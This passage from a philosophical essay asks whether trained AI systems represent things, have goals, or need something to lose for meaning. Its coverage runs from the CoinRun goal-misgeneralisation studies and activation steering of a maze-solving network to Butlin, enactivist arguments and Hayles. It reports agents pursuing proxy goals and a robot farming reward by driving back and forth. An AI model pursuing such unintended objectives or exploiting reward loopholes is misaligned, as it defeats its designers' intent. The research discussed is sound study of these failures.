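However, a system can represent its surroundings without knowing the laws of nature. Kepler had some very accurate beliefs about Mars without knowing the law of gravity. The orbit experiment is strong evidence that the network doesn't represent gravitational force, but weaker evidence that it doesn't represent where the planets are.

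We could adapt the method to test whether a robot's states are about the dock. The robot described earlier has learned to find its dock by a hum as well as by the lamp. We teach it to sound a buzzer whenever the dock is on its left, with only the lamp as a cue, and then test it with the lamp off. If it sounds the buzzer when the hum comes from the left, its network treats the two cues as signs of the same thing. If it has to learn the task again for the hum, it probably has separate habits for light and sound, and no state that is about the dock.

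## Whether training by reward gives a system goals

A system can represent its surroundings without trying to bring anything about. The video model V-JEPA, for example, made predictions about hidden objects but never acted on them. Training by reward might give a system goals, because it strengthens whatever leads to a certain outcome. Whether it does depends on what "goal" means, and people who write about machines use the word in at least four senses.

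### Four things called a goal

The designers of the lamp-following robot wanted it to keep its battery charged, so they wrote a reward function, the rule for giving rewards. Training then gave the robot behaviour that tends towards a certain outcome. The robot may also have an internal goal, a state that represents an outcome and drives action towards it, as your intention to catch a train makes you check the time and walk faster.

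As long as the lamp stands at the dock, all of these seem to lead to the same place. They come apart when somebody carries the lamp to the other end of the room:

| Sense of "goal" | What it is for the robot | Does driving to the moved lamp achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' purpose | A charged battery | No |
| Reward function | Being on the dock | No |
| Outcome that behaviour tends towards | Being at the lamp | Yes |
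| Internal goal | Possibly none | Only if the robot has one and it is about the lamp |

After training, the designers can delete the reward function, and the robot will drive just as before. So the reward function is not part of the finished robot, although it helps explain why the robot turned out as it did.

An internal goal is harder to establish, because a robot can reach a lamp just by turning towards the brighter side. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest looking for whether a goal combines with new knowledge, which is how psychologists distinguish goals from habits. If experimenters move the water in a maze and a rat needs very little training to stop going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal. The robot would fail this test because its weights no longer change, so it would drive to the misplaced lamp every time.

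Goals also combine in a way that behaviour doesn't. Suppose a rat has learned two routes to a large cheese, one passing a small blue cheese and the other a small pink one. Averaging the routes would take the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would work out a route that collects all three.

### What a reward function can express

A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and the designers could double every reward without changing which behaviour is best. Abel and Ho therefore treat rewards as a kind of notation. In their view, the meaning of a reward function is a ranking of the possible policies.

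Small changes to a reward function can change how it ranks behaviors. Suppose designers reward a robot for reaching its dock, and also reward it whenever it gets closer. Unless they subtract a matching amount when it moves away, the robot can collect more reward by driving back and forth than by arriving.

Some rankings cannot be written in this notation. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that in any finite environment, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward function can capture if the reward depends only on the latest step. For example, a robot might go back and forth between two rooms, each with a left and a right door to the other. We would accept the robot always using the left doors or always using the right doors, but not mixing them. The reward for the left door in the second room would then have to be higher than for the right door,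 so that "left, left" beats "left, right", and also lower, so that "right, right" beats "right, left". A reward that also took account of the previous door would solve the problem.

### Agents that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration that an agent can learn to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded used a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. A program generated the levels, so memorising a few of them was no use. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

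The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agents kept their abilities in the new levels but used them to reach the wrong place.

An agent like this still picks up many coins by accident, because they lie in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, one such agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

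An agent that ran to the end of the level could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through and kept going every time, which suggests that it was just moving right. The result was different for the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the part that chooses movements. Its estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them, even though the designers had rewarded coins.

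In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in the training had favoured colour over shape, but the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This resembles the problem of the frog and the fly, except that here the researchers could separate colour from shape and see which one the agent followed.

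More varied training makes the difference much smaller. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also offered a way to tell a misdirected agent from one that has merely broken down. It compares two explanations of a path τ, one that the agent was pursuing some reward function *R*, and another that it was following a fixed rule *d*:

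p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) p(R), and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) p(d).

If the agent earns little reward but p_agent is larger, it has misgeneralised. One test in a small grid world used a path to the place where the goal used to be. The path's negative log probability was 14.1 on the agent explanation and 30 on the device explanation, which strongly favours the agent. For a memorised path that went wrong when the starting point changed, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device. The method depends on which reward functions and rules are listed. A light-follower made of two wires might count as an agent seeking the lamp if nobody listed the rule "turn towards the brighter side". Even with better lists, the method would identify only the outcome that behaviour tends towards, not an internal goal.

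### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for an internal goal in a network that Langosco's group had trained. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right-hand corner. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes divided predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

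About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Each grid is laid out like a rough map of the maze, and on 11 of them the researchers saw high values where the cheese was. They replaced the numbers in these 11 grids with numbers from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the dividing point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the grids affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

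Next, the researchers raised a single number in one grid. The network often steered to the corresponding part of the maze rather than to the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and it was harder for places far from the usual path to the corner. Moving the cheese worked better than changing all 11 grids, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in other ways.

Mini and colleagues call these grids goal representations. The experiment is good evidence that the network represents where the cheese is and uses that information, but this may be closer to a belief than to a goal. If you convince someone heading to the station that it is on the left, they will turn left, but you have not changed where they want to go. Another experiment supports this reading. When the researchers subtracted the difference that cheese made to the network's activity, the network stopped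 pursuing the cheese, much as if it had become invisible.

They also made the network more likely to head for the corner by adding a pattern calculated from the difference between a maze and a copy whose corner was higher up. This too could have changed the network's information about the maze rather than any goal. To find an internal goal, researchers would need to change the network's destination without changing that information. For example, they could train an agent to fetch cheese sometimes and avoid it at other times, then look for an internal state that reverses this behaviour without affecting the agent's information about where the cheese is. The Sokoban player's plans are closer to an internal goal, because they represent pushes that the agent has not yet made.

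### Whether goals can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such search can be objective. One measure they criticise scores a system by how well we can predict its choices if we assume it is pursuing a given goal. A mouse that always takes the best route to some cheese scores highly, and one that wanders at random scores zero. But if every route leads into a black hole, the mouse will end up there however it moves, so the score can't show whether it wants to get there.

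More generally, Rajcic and Søgaard object that goals can always be described more finely. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Looking inside the mouse may not help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and a mouse may seek cheese while registering only something yellow. They also cite research on mice whose brains encoded the animal's progress through a task rather than the goal itself.

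They support this with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against internal goals, because the networks only sorted data points and had no outcome to bring about. The classifier also had to find something common to the weights of separately trained networks, whereas Mini and colleagues studied the activity of one network as it ran. Each network might encode its task differently, in which case the classifier could fail even though the information was there.

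Researchers are now extending these methods to larger systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines evidence from an agent's behaviour and from inside the agent. But language-model agents learned from text full of people's descriptions of their own goals, so finding a goal inside one would be weak evidence that goals can arise without language.

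### Butlin's case for artificial agency

A different approach is to ask how a system came to behave as it does. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin starts from Dretske's theory, on which a system acts if it has learned to produce an output because one of its internal states indicates something. Butlin objects that this counts too many systems as acting. AlexNet, a network trained to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, has a pattern of activity that indicates pandas, and it has learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs. But AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, only performing a function, as a heart does.

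Butlin locates the difference in training. AlexNet receives the right answer after each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. A system trained by reward receives only a score, and what it does now affects the situations it will face later. He therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if:

1. A process that includes learning has led it to give certain outputs in response to certain inputs.
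2. That process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

His main example is Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ makes later rewards count for a little less.

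Suppose the lamp-following robot learned in this way and reached the dock in two turns. Arriving earns 1, γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and each adjustment covers half the difference. After one trip, the estimate for the second turn is 0.5 and the estimate for the first is still zero. On the next trip, the first turn again earns nothing, but its estimate rises to 0.225 because it leads to a place where a good turn is available. The robot comes to make the first turn because of what that turn makes possible, which is what Butlin means by instrumental behaviour.

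By this standard, the lookout and the captain who learn a code by drawing balls from urns are not agents, because their choices do not affect where the British land next. A language model trained only to predict text is not an agent either. It could become one if developers then trained it on tasks where its outputs changed its later inputs and the reward depended on the whole sequence.

Butlin also denies agency to a network that merely mimics the robot. Engineers could record the robot's turns and train another network to copy them by giving it the correct turn for each input. The copy may drive exactly like the original, but he holds that it has no goals, because its training did not depend on where the turns led. The same view implies that a trained robot remains an agent after its weights stop changing. Anyone who thinks that goals depend on how a system works now, rather than how it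 came about, will find both conclusions hard to accept.

The CoinRun agent's goal depends on whether we identify it by the agent's behaviour, which points to the right-hand end of the level, or by its training history, which points to the coin. Langosco and colleagues treat the agent as competently pursuing a different objective from the intended one. If we follow Butlin and identify the goal by the feedback that training promoted, the goal was the reward for reaching the coin, and an agent that runs past the coin is failing at its own goal. Butlin's account is about the standards that apply to the agent, so it can describe this as an error, but it is less useful for predicting where the agent will go.

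Butlin says that a goal in his sense is not something the agent has in mind, and that having one need not distinguish purposeful behaviour from habit. The lamp-following robot can therefore have such a goal without having an internal goal.

### Stricter conditions

Other accounts require more. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that the essential property of an agent is its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require that a system's actions be grounded in beliefs and desires, make sense given its model of the world, and have causes that an observer can trace. These conditions would exclude the robot if it only turns towards light, however it was trained. The Sokoban player comes closer to meeting them, since it seems to form and revise plans, but it is unclear whether it has anything like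 a desire.

Similarly, Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems trained by reward can meet the conditions for minimal agency, while those that use a model to search through possible futures may act for reasons. It seems better to treat these as different degrees of agency than to argue about which one counts as agency. The stricter accounts come closest to describing internal goals, because a system that compares possible outcomes has to represent them, but these accounts don't include language among their conditions.

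### Rewards that come from outside

Someone may accept all this and still object that the goals belong to the designers, because they wrote the reward function. Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, give a careful version of this objection in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and separately whether its criteria for success come from the system itself. An image classifier meets neither condition. A thermostat can register how far the room is from the target temperature, but somebody else sets the target. A system trained by reward can also learn whether a long series of actions was worthwhile, but its criteria still come from outside.

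Some researchers reward systems for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings, rather than for reaching a set target. Rafiee and Sutton consider this an improvement, but they think full autonomy would require standards that arise from the system's own organisation, as an organism's standards arise from its need to maintain itself.

They are right about where the criteria come from, but the resulting goals need not belong to someone else. Animals did not choose their criteria either. Natural selection favoured ancestors that left more descendants, and their offspring inherited a liking for sweet things. If a goal had to originate within an animal to be its own, no animal would have goals of its own. An animal's goals can also differ from what selection favoured. Langosco and colleagues point out that people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many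 descendants as possible.

Unlike evolution, designers have intentions. But those intentions shaped the robot only through what they favoured, just as the shepherd's preference for certain dogs shaped the dogs. A programming accident that produced the same reward function would have produced the same robot.

A more serious difference is that evolution gave the rat its own means of evaluating what happens to it. When pressing a lever brings something sweet, the rat's brain registers this as good and makes another press more likely. The robot's reward function stays in the training program, so the finished robot has nothing that would register arriving at the dock as a success. In this respect, training shaped the robot as evolution shapes a reflex. An agent that kept its critic and continued to learn from it would be more like the rat. The critic in CoinRun even learned a standard that nobody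 gave it, assigning value to walls although the designers had rewarded only coins.

Butlin's account further limits the comparison with evolution. Natural selection acts on populations and gives hearts and eyes their functions, but a heart has no goals. Butlin thinks goals arise when a process of learning or selection takes account of how one action affects the opportunities for the next. The comparison therefore refutes the claim that outside criteria can never give a system standards of its own, but it doesn't show that every system trained by reward has goals, or that success is good for the system.

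### Definite goals without words

Training can make a goal definite without words. The instruction "Fetch the coin" distinguishes the coin from the end of the level, but agents trained with coins in varied places learned that distinction too. The long series of rewarded runs failed to teach it because the coin was always in the same place.

In their questions about cheese, Rajcic and Søgaard also conflate two kinds of vagueness, breadth and indefiniteness. If a mouse treats cheddar and mozzarella alike in every situation, its goal may be broad enough to cover both. The goal would be indefinite if nothing about the mouse's behaviour, internal states or history settled whether it was seeking cheese or something else that always accompanied cheese. Goals stated in words have the same weakness. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves ask whether someone whose goal is to obtain cheese has achieved it on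 becoming the legal owner of some.

Language makes some goals much easier to have. It is hard to see how a robot could aim to finish charging before a public holiday without something like a calendar and a concept of holidays. Words also let people give a goal to someone who has never experienced the outcome. But a system can have the goal of reaching a destination without such concepts or verbal instructions, though it must respond differently to the destination and to whatever usually accompanies it.

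The lamp-following robot has not had the training for this. Its behaviour suggests that its goal is to reach the lamp, although its training history suggests the dock, and perhaps nothing inside it settles which is right. The designers could train it further after adding a hum to the dock and placing decoy lamps around the room that earn no reward. If the robot learned to drive past the decoys, and to find the dock by sound when the dock's lamp was off, it would have a goal, and we could no longer plausibly describe that goal as reaching a lamp.

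## The argument that meaning requires something to lose

Suppose the designers give the lamp-following robot this extra training, so that it ignores decoy lamps and can find its dock by sound in the dark. Some philosophers and biologists would still say that neither the lamp nor the hum means anything to the robot, because it is no better off for arriving. Their argument runs like this:

1. Something can be a sign for a system only if outcomes can be better or worse for that system.
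2. Outcomes can be better or worse for a system only if it has to act to keep itself in existence.
3. Present AI systems do not have to do this.
4. So nothing is a sign for a present AI system.

The argument is compatible with the experiments on trained networks. Someone who accepts it can agree that the Sokoban-playing network forms plans and still deny that the boxes matter to it as a cat matters to a mouse. Most defenders of the argument are enactivists, but unlike Hutto and Myin, they find meaning in bacteria, which have no public symbols.

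### Metabolism and sugar

The philosopher Hans Jonas set out the central idea in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, an organism lasts only as long as it keeps replacing the matter it is made of. Jonas called this "needful freedom", because the organism does not depend on any particular matter but always needs some. He thought that this gives an organism a concern for its own existence, which machines lack. A target-seeking torpedo still exists when it is switched off, but an organism that stops for good is dead. By this standard, the robot with a flat battery is like the torpedo.

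The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela came to a similar view from cell biology. He and Humberto Maturana defined living things by autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a network of reactions makes the molecules that keep the network going, including the membrane around it. Varela (1997) held that living systems bring forth significance because they are autonomous. His best-known example is sugar, which becomes food only when an organism can metabolize it. Thompson (2011) writes that bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient because sucrose is food for them and more of it is better than less. Many strains of *E. coli* cannot use sucrose, which supports Varela's point, since the same molecule is food for some bacteria and not for others.

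On this account, what is good for a cell depends on how the cell works now, not on its history. Swampman is therefore less of a problem for this account than for teleosemantics. A bacterium that lightning assembled by chance would have no selected functions, but it would starve without food, so sugar would be good for it from the start.

Varela had earlier found significance in something that was not alive, a simulated ring of cells described in *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation* (Varela, 1988). Each cell is 0 or 1 and changes according to its neighbours. The ring drifts among random 0s and 1s, and a cell that bumps into one takes on its value. Under one rule, a bump changes the ring's pattern and a second bump in the same place changes it back, so only odd numbers of bumps have a lasting effect. Varela thought that a system's history of encounters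 determines what is relevant to it. But the ring has nothing to lose, because it continues no matter what it bumps into. Either relevance can arise without stakes, or Varela's account was incomplete.

In 2002, Varela and Andreas Weber drew on Jonas to argue that self-producing systems have purposes of their own. Barrett credits their paper with turning enactivists towards questions of value, and says Ezequiel Di Paolo led the work that followed.

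### The limits of survival

Di Paolo argued in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005) that autopoiesis as Varela and Maturana first defined it could not explain sense-making, the enactivists' term for how an organism evaluates its surroundings by what they mean for it. By that definition alone, a cell either produces itself or doesn't, so a slowly starving cell is no worse off than a well-fed one until it dies.

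Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, which he defined in relation to the limits of survival. Let *x* be the state of a system, including such things as its temperature and energy reserves, and let V be the set of viable states, those in which the system can keep itself going. The system persists as long as *x* is in V and breaks down when *x* crosses the boundary. It is adaptive if, at least in some circumstances, it can do two things:

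- distinguish between changes that take it towards the boundary and changes that take it away;
- respond to the first kind of change so that it stops or reverses before reaching the boundary.

An imaginary cell burns one unit of energy a minute and dies when its reserve reaches zero. In poor water it absorbs 0.6 units a minute, so its reserve falls by 0.4 a minute and a cell with 10 units has 25 minutes to live. In rich water it absorbs 1.2 units a minute, so its reserve rises by 0.2 a minute. The cell is alive in both places, but the rich water is better for it. If the cell is adaptive, it responds to this difference, for instance by swimming away from poor water and staying in rich water.

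Real bacteria fit the definition less neatly. *E. coli* steers mainly by what binds to its receptors, not by its energy reserves, so it is also attracted to methylaspartate, which is useless to it. It also has a receptor called Aer that responds to changes in its energy metabolism, which comes closer to what Di Paolo describes. If the bacterium's response to attractants counts as adaptivity too, the obvious reason is that natural selection favoured that response, but this brings back the historical theories that the enactive account seemed to avoid.

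### Applying the argument to computers

In *Incomplete Nature* (2012), Deacon called computers "conduits through which people (programmers) express themselves". He argued that a computation only passes on constraints that people imposed on the machine, whereas a living thing generates the constraints that keep it going. The word "conduit" fits a trained network less well than a payroll program, because nobody wrote the network's weights. But Deacon's point about constraints applies to both, because running either one does nothing to maintain the computer it runs on.

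Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, make a related case about language models. They argue that human language has three features that the models lack:

- Embodiment: speakers have bodies whose needs and experiences give them reasons to talk.
- Participation: speakers steer and repair a conversation together. For example, one study found that people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds.
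- Precariousness: the processes that make up a self-producing system tend to lead it towards dissolution, and the organisation of the whole has to counteract this.

Their main example is "algospeak", the words people invent to get past automatic filters on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". People invent these words because they badly want to discuss subjects the filters suppress. Birhane and McGann say that ChatGPT, by contrast, risks nothing when it generates text. They add that if language models were under similar pressure, we would probably already see them steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about.

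Some of this evidence concerns behaviour that could change. Developers can train a model to ask for clarification, and inventing words to evade a filter would not give a model anything to lose. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) applies the same three conditions and credits some disembodied language agents with participation, but not with embodiment or precariousness. Downes, a commentator on education and technology, objects that he knows nobody who holds one of the views Birhane and McGann attack, that language models capture a language completely. These objections do not refute the point about precariousness, because that point concerns how a model stays in existence, not what it writes.

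Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, likewise deny that language models are autonomous agents. They compare them with a bacterium swimming towards sugar, and the revised paper also covers models that reason at length and use tools. The comparison comes out roughly like this:

| Condition for agency | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: it sustains itself as a distinct thing | Makes its own parts and membrane | Depends on people and machines to maintain it |
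| Normativity: its own organisation sets its standards | Needs some chemicals and is harmed by others | Gets its standards from training |
| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its actions | Regulates its own movement and intake | Mostly responds to prompts, though less passively when it works as an agent |

Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what "the system" is when discussing a language model. It might be the text passing through the network, the network's operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" because it draws on what people wrote for their own purposes but has no purposes itself.

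Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to, and they take this as evidence that it has no standards of its own. This is weak evidence now that models trained to reason at length often correct an earlier step without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that the standard still came from training, but then their case depends on the standard's origin, not on whether the model can apply it.

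### Being right and being better off

The claim that signs require stakes is plausible if "means something to" means "matters to". A fire alarm's signal matters to the people in the building but not to the alarm itself. Representation, however, requires a state that can be right or wrong about something, and a system can be right about something without being better off for it.

Suppose a fox causes one in twenty of the rustles a rabbit hears. If the rabbit bolts, it loses a few seconds of grazing, but if it stays, it may die, so it is better off bolting every time. If the state that makes it bolt represents a fox, that state is wrong nineteen times out of twenty. Conversely, a person can correctly count the windows of a house across the street even when nothing depends on the number.

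A defender of the argument can reply that a state can mean something even if nothing depends on it. The person counting windows is a living creature with plenty to lose, and perhaps only such creatures can have states that mean anything. But this reply needs further argument, because what the person could lose no longer helps explain why the count is about windows or what makes it correct. Teleosemantics tries to explain both by the results of the state's past use, and in a machine those results can be rewards instead of survival.

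The defender might also say that if success makes no difference to a system, the standard of success must belong to somebody else, as with the drinks machine. But a heart can fail at its function, and that standard belongs to nobody. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that nothing matters to current machines, but much weaker reason to think that their states are not about anything.

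### Bees, soldiers and candle flames

A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed stinger lodges in the skin and tears out of her body. She has still done what guard bees are supposed to do. If her only standard were her own survival, stinging would be a malfunction. An enactivist could say that the colony is the system that maintains itself, but then the intruder would be a sign for the colony, even though the individual bee detects and attacks it.

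Evolution explains the bee's behaviour more simply. The workers in a colony are close relatives, and colonies that defend their nests leave more descendants. *What is Agency?* (Virenque and Mossio, 2023) examines the theory that agency depends on self-maintenance, and lists the relationship between agency and evolution as one of the theory's challenges.

Evolution doesn't easily explain why a soldier might throw himself on a grenade to save people unrelated to him. Barandiaran and Almendros think that people maintain an identity as well as a body, which could help explain such cases. In their view, a person's habits form a network that sustains itself through action, and people get norms from maintaining that network. A philosopher tries to write a sentence correctly because she sees herself as a philosopher, not because a bad sentence would endanger her life. Similarly, the soldier may act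 because he sees himself as a loyal comrade.

But the soldier's act destroys his network of habits along with his body. A self-maintaining system can seemingly develop norms that require its own destruction. A defender can still hold that norms begin only in such systems, but needs to explain why they could not begin elsewhere. If habits can supply norms without metabolism, a machine with the right sort of habits might have norms without being alive.

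Barrett identifies a different gap, which is that the norms enactivists define explicitly only rule out whatever would destroy the system. A well-fed animal can survive in many ways, and the boundary of V does not rank them, even though animals play, explore, and prefer some companions to others.

Survival also doesn't seem to be enough to produce meaning. A candle flame sustains itself by melting and vaporising the wax that fuels it, and it is precarious because it goes out if this process stops. But it doesn't interpret the draught that makes it flicker.

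The argument is only that self-maintenance is necessary for meaning, so this doesn't refute it. Thompson agrees that self-production alone is not enough. He describes systems that produce and repair their own boundary but have no metabolism, so they cannot adjust to their surroundings as bacteria do. Di Paolo's account also excludes the flame, because the flame does not detect that it is close to going out and change what it does in response.

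The flame cannot detect a trend and respond to it. A machine can do this without being precarious, as a robot does if it heads for its dock when its charge runs low. So defenders of the argument have to explain why the trend must be towards the system's own destruction. They can say that otherwise somebody outside the system has to choose the limit. People make the same objection to rewards chosen by designers, but a standard that comes from outside can still become the system's own.

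Present AI systems do not have to maintain themselves. Developers discard models that perform badly, but a chatbot doesn't rebuild its own weights or find its own electricity, and if someone deletes one copy, another will run just as well. This is a fact about current engineering, however, and need not be true of all machines. Birhane and McGann accept that engineers may one day develop artificial linguistic agents, and *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* proposes a machine whose ability to keep going would depend partly on its own actions.

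### Hayles and the charge of "biologism"

In *Can Computers Create Meanings?* (2019), the American literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles rejects the requirement of self-maintenance. Her book *Unthought* (2017) defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". The definition does not mention life or consciousness, and she applies it to computers as well as organisms.

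Hayles accepts much of what biosemioticians claim about living things. For example, a deciduous tree withdraws sap from its branches when autumn temperatures fall. In Peirce's terms, the drop in temperature is the sign, the withdrawal of sap is the interpretant, and the coming winter is the object. But she objects when Deacon and Wendy Wheeler, another writer on biosemiotics, conclude that computers can't do anything similar because they are not autonomous. She calls this "biologism", the mistake of applying biological reasoning to computational media. She argues that life had to become autonomous to arise, but computers develop through partnership with people, so there is no reason to expect them to meet the same condition.

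According to Hayles, computers reverse biological evolution in two ways. Their design and purpose take the place of survival and reproduction. They also start with symbols, in the form of logic gates, and have to build up to flexible behaviour, whereas life had to cope with unpredictable surroundings from the beginning and only much later produced creatures that use abstract symbols.

Hayles describes what a computer can know using the term "umwelt", which the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used for the world as a particular organism encounters it. A computer has information about the time from its internal clock, about how its layers of code are related, and sometimes about whether it has a virus. To save time, some programs also anticipate the result of a subroutine and continue, then redo the work if the prediction was wrong. Hayles thinks a computer "understands" its results in this limited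 sense, though not as a person would.

Hayles's main argument is about what she calls cognitive assemblages, in which people and machines process information together. Deacon wrote that a completed computation does nothing more than rearrange matter and energy in the device. Hayles calls this absurd, since matching what computers now do would arguably take the full-time labour of all 7.4 billion people then alive. Noller (2025) similarly treats language models as constitutive parts of extended human sense-making. *Bacteria to AI* (Hayles, 2025) develops her view into an "integrated cognitive framework" that covers meaning-making in bacteria, plants, animals, humans and some forms of AI.

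The charge of biologism has some force. Showing how meaning arose in organisms does not show that it can't arise any other way. Birhane and McGann say that a language model is no more like a human speaker than an Airbus is like a hummingbird. But an Airbus flies, though it works very differently from a hummingbird, so the comparison supports Hayles's point at least as well as theirs.

Her positive case is less convincing. Her definition of cognition already includes the words "interprets" and "meaning", so it cannot show that a computer does more than process signals. The labour that computers save doesn't show this either, because a combine harvester also does the work of many people. If a computer contributes to meaning only in partnership with people, the meaning may still come entirely from them. Hayles writes that the purposes of these systems presumably benefit the people who interact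 with them, which is what we would expect if the meaning were derived from people.

The umwelt has a similar problem. A computer contains information about the time, but, as with Hutto and Myin's tree rings, that is not enough for meaning. A program that guesses a result and corrects itself is a better example, because it treats some of its own states as mistaken. But it does so by a rule that a programmer wrote, and the mistake is about another part of the computer rather than the outside world.

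Hayles's strongest examples are systems that depend less on a human partner. One is a proposed vision system for docking with a satellite. It would estimate the satellite's position and orientation from camera images, build a description of the scene, and use its knowledge of how such scenes change to check what it had seen and plan its approach. If it got the orientation wrong, its plan could fail even if nobody noticed the error. This supports her claim that such a machine can interpret its surroundings, but the support comes from the system's dealings with a real satellite, not from its work for people.

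### The sense-making dilemma

Enactivists have often appealed to what machines could not do. In *The Blind Spot* (2024), Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Evan Thompson argue that no AI system comes close to realising relevance, which means picking out what matters in a situation. Shortly before the book appeared, Frank objected in Big Think even to saying that chatbots "hallucinate", because hallucinations happen in experience, which he regards as the precondition of everything else.

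*Sense-Making Reconsidered* replies that this position gets much of its force from the failures of earlier AI. Those systems lacked common sense, but language models have now overcome that problem in practice. The paper concludes that enactivists must accept one of two things:

- language models make sense of things, even though they have no living bodies;
- competence with language does not require sense-making.

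The paper treats language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological form of embodiment. It argues that denying this would threaten the central claim of *The Blind Spot*, that human cognition is intertwined with lived experience. If a system can use language well without making sense of anything, perhaps people's ability to use language doesn't depend on their experience either. The paper proposes that enactivists work out which aspects of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

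But that threat is weaker than it looks, because two systems can do the same thing in different ways. A calculator can multiply without understanding numbers, but people's understanding of numbers may still play a part in their arithmetic. Similarly, a language model might manage without sense-making even if people cannot.

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt denies that language models understand meaning, but notes that they learn from patterns in text that people produced while making sense of the world. These patterns can make up remarkably well for the context a model lacks. On this view, a language model does not need to make sense of anything itself, but it would not work if people had not already done so.

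*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), written by enactivists, looks for a middle position. It denies that talking to a language model is the kind of joint sense-making that occurs between people, but still regards it as a form of sense-making distributed between person and machine, which it calls "susceptive". Because the model is not a real partner, the person has to do more to keep the exchange meaningful. This account describes what happens to the person, but it does not show that anything means something to the model.

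Durt's explanation also doesn't work for systems that learn without human examples. Hayles describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of the board game Go and learned by playing against itself. After 70 hours it beat AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, 100 games to none. People supplied the rules, including what counts as winning, but the program could not have learned from human play how to judge positions.

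Enactivists can say that Go does not require sense-making, and can say the same of any other skill a machine acquires. But having something to lose was supposed to explain how organisms pick out what is relevant. If systems with nothing to lose can also do this, then having something to lose is at most one way to do it.

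## Machines built to maintain their own condition

If meaning requires something to lose, engineers could try to build a machine that has something to lose. Researchers have made attempts with simulated animals, robots, image classifiers and language-model agents. What these systems stand to lose varies a great deal, and it helps to separate three grades of stakes:

- Labelled need: a program contains a number that somebody has called "energy", and when it reaches zero nothing happens except what the program specifies.
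- Working dependence: a device really does stop working if it neglects itself.
- Self-production: a system makes and replaces its own parts, as a bacterium does.

The lamp-following robot already has a working dependence on its battery, although its network doesn't register how much charge is left.

### Rewards that depend on need

In most reinforcement learning, an outcome earns the same reward every time. Reaching the dock is worth as much to the training program when the robot's battery is full as when it is nearly flat. Food, by contrast, is worth more to a hungry rat than to one that has just eaten. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offered a formula for this. A set point is the level at which a body tries to keep some quantity, such as its temperature or blood sugar. They define an animal's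 drive as the distance between its internal state and its set points, and reward as the reduction in drive. For a single quantity *h* with set point *s*, the simplest version is

D(h) = |s − h|, and reward = D(h) − D(h + k),

where *k* is the amount that the outcome adds to *h*. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a piece of food adds 10:

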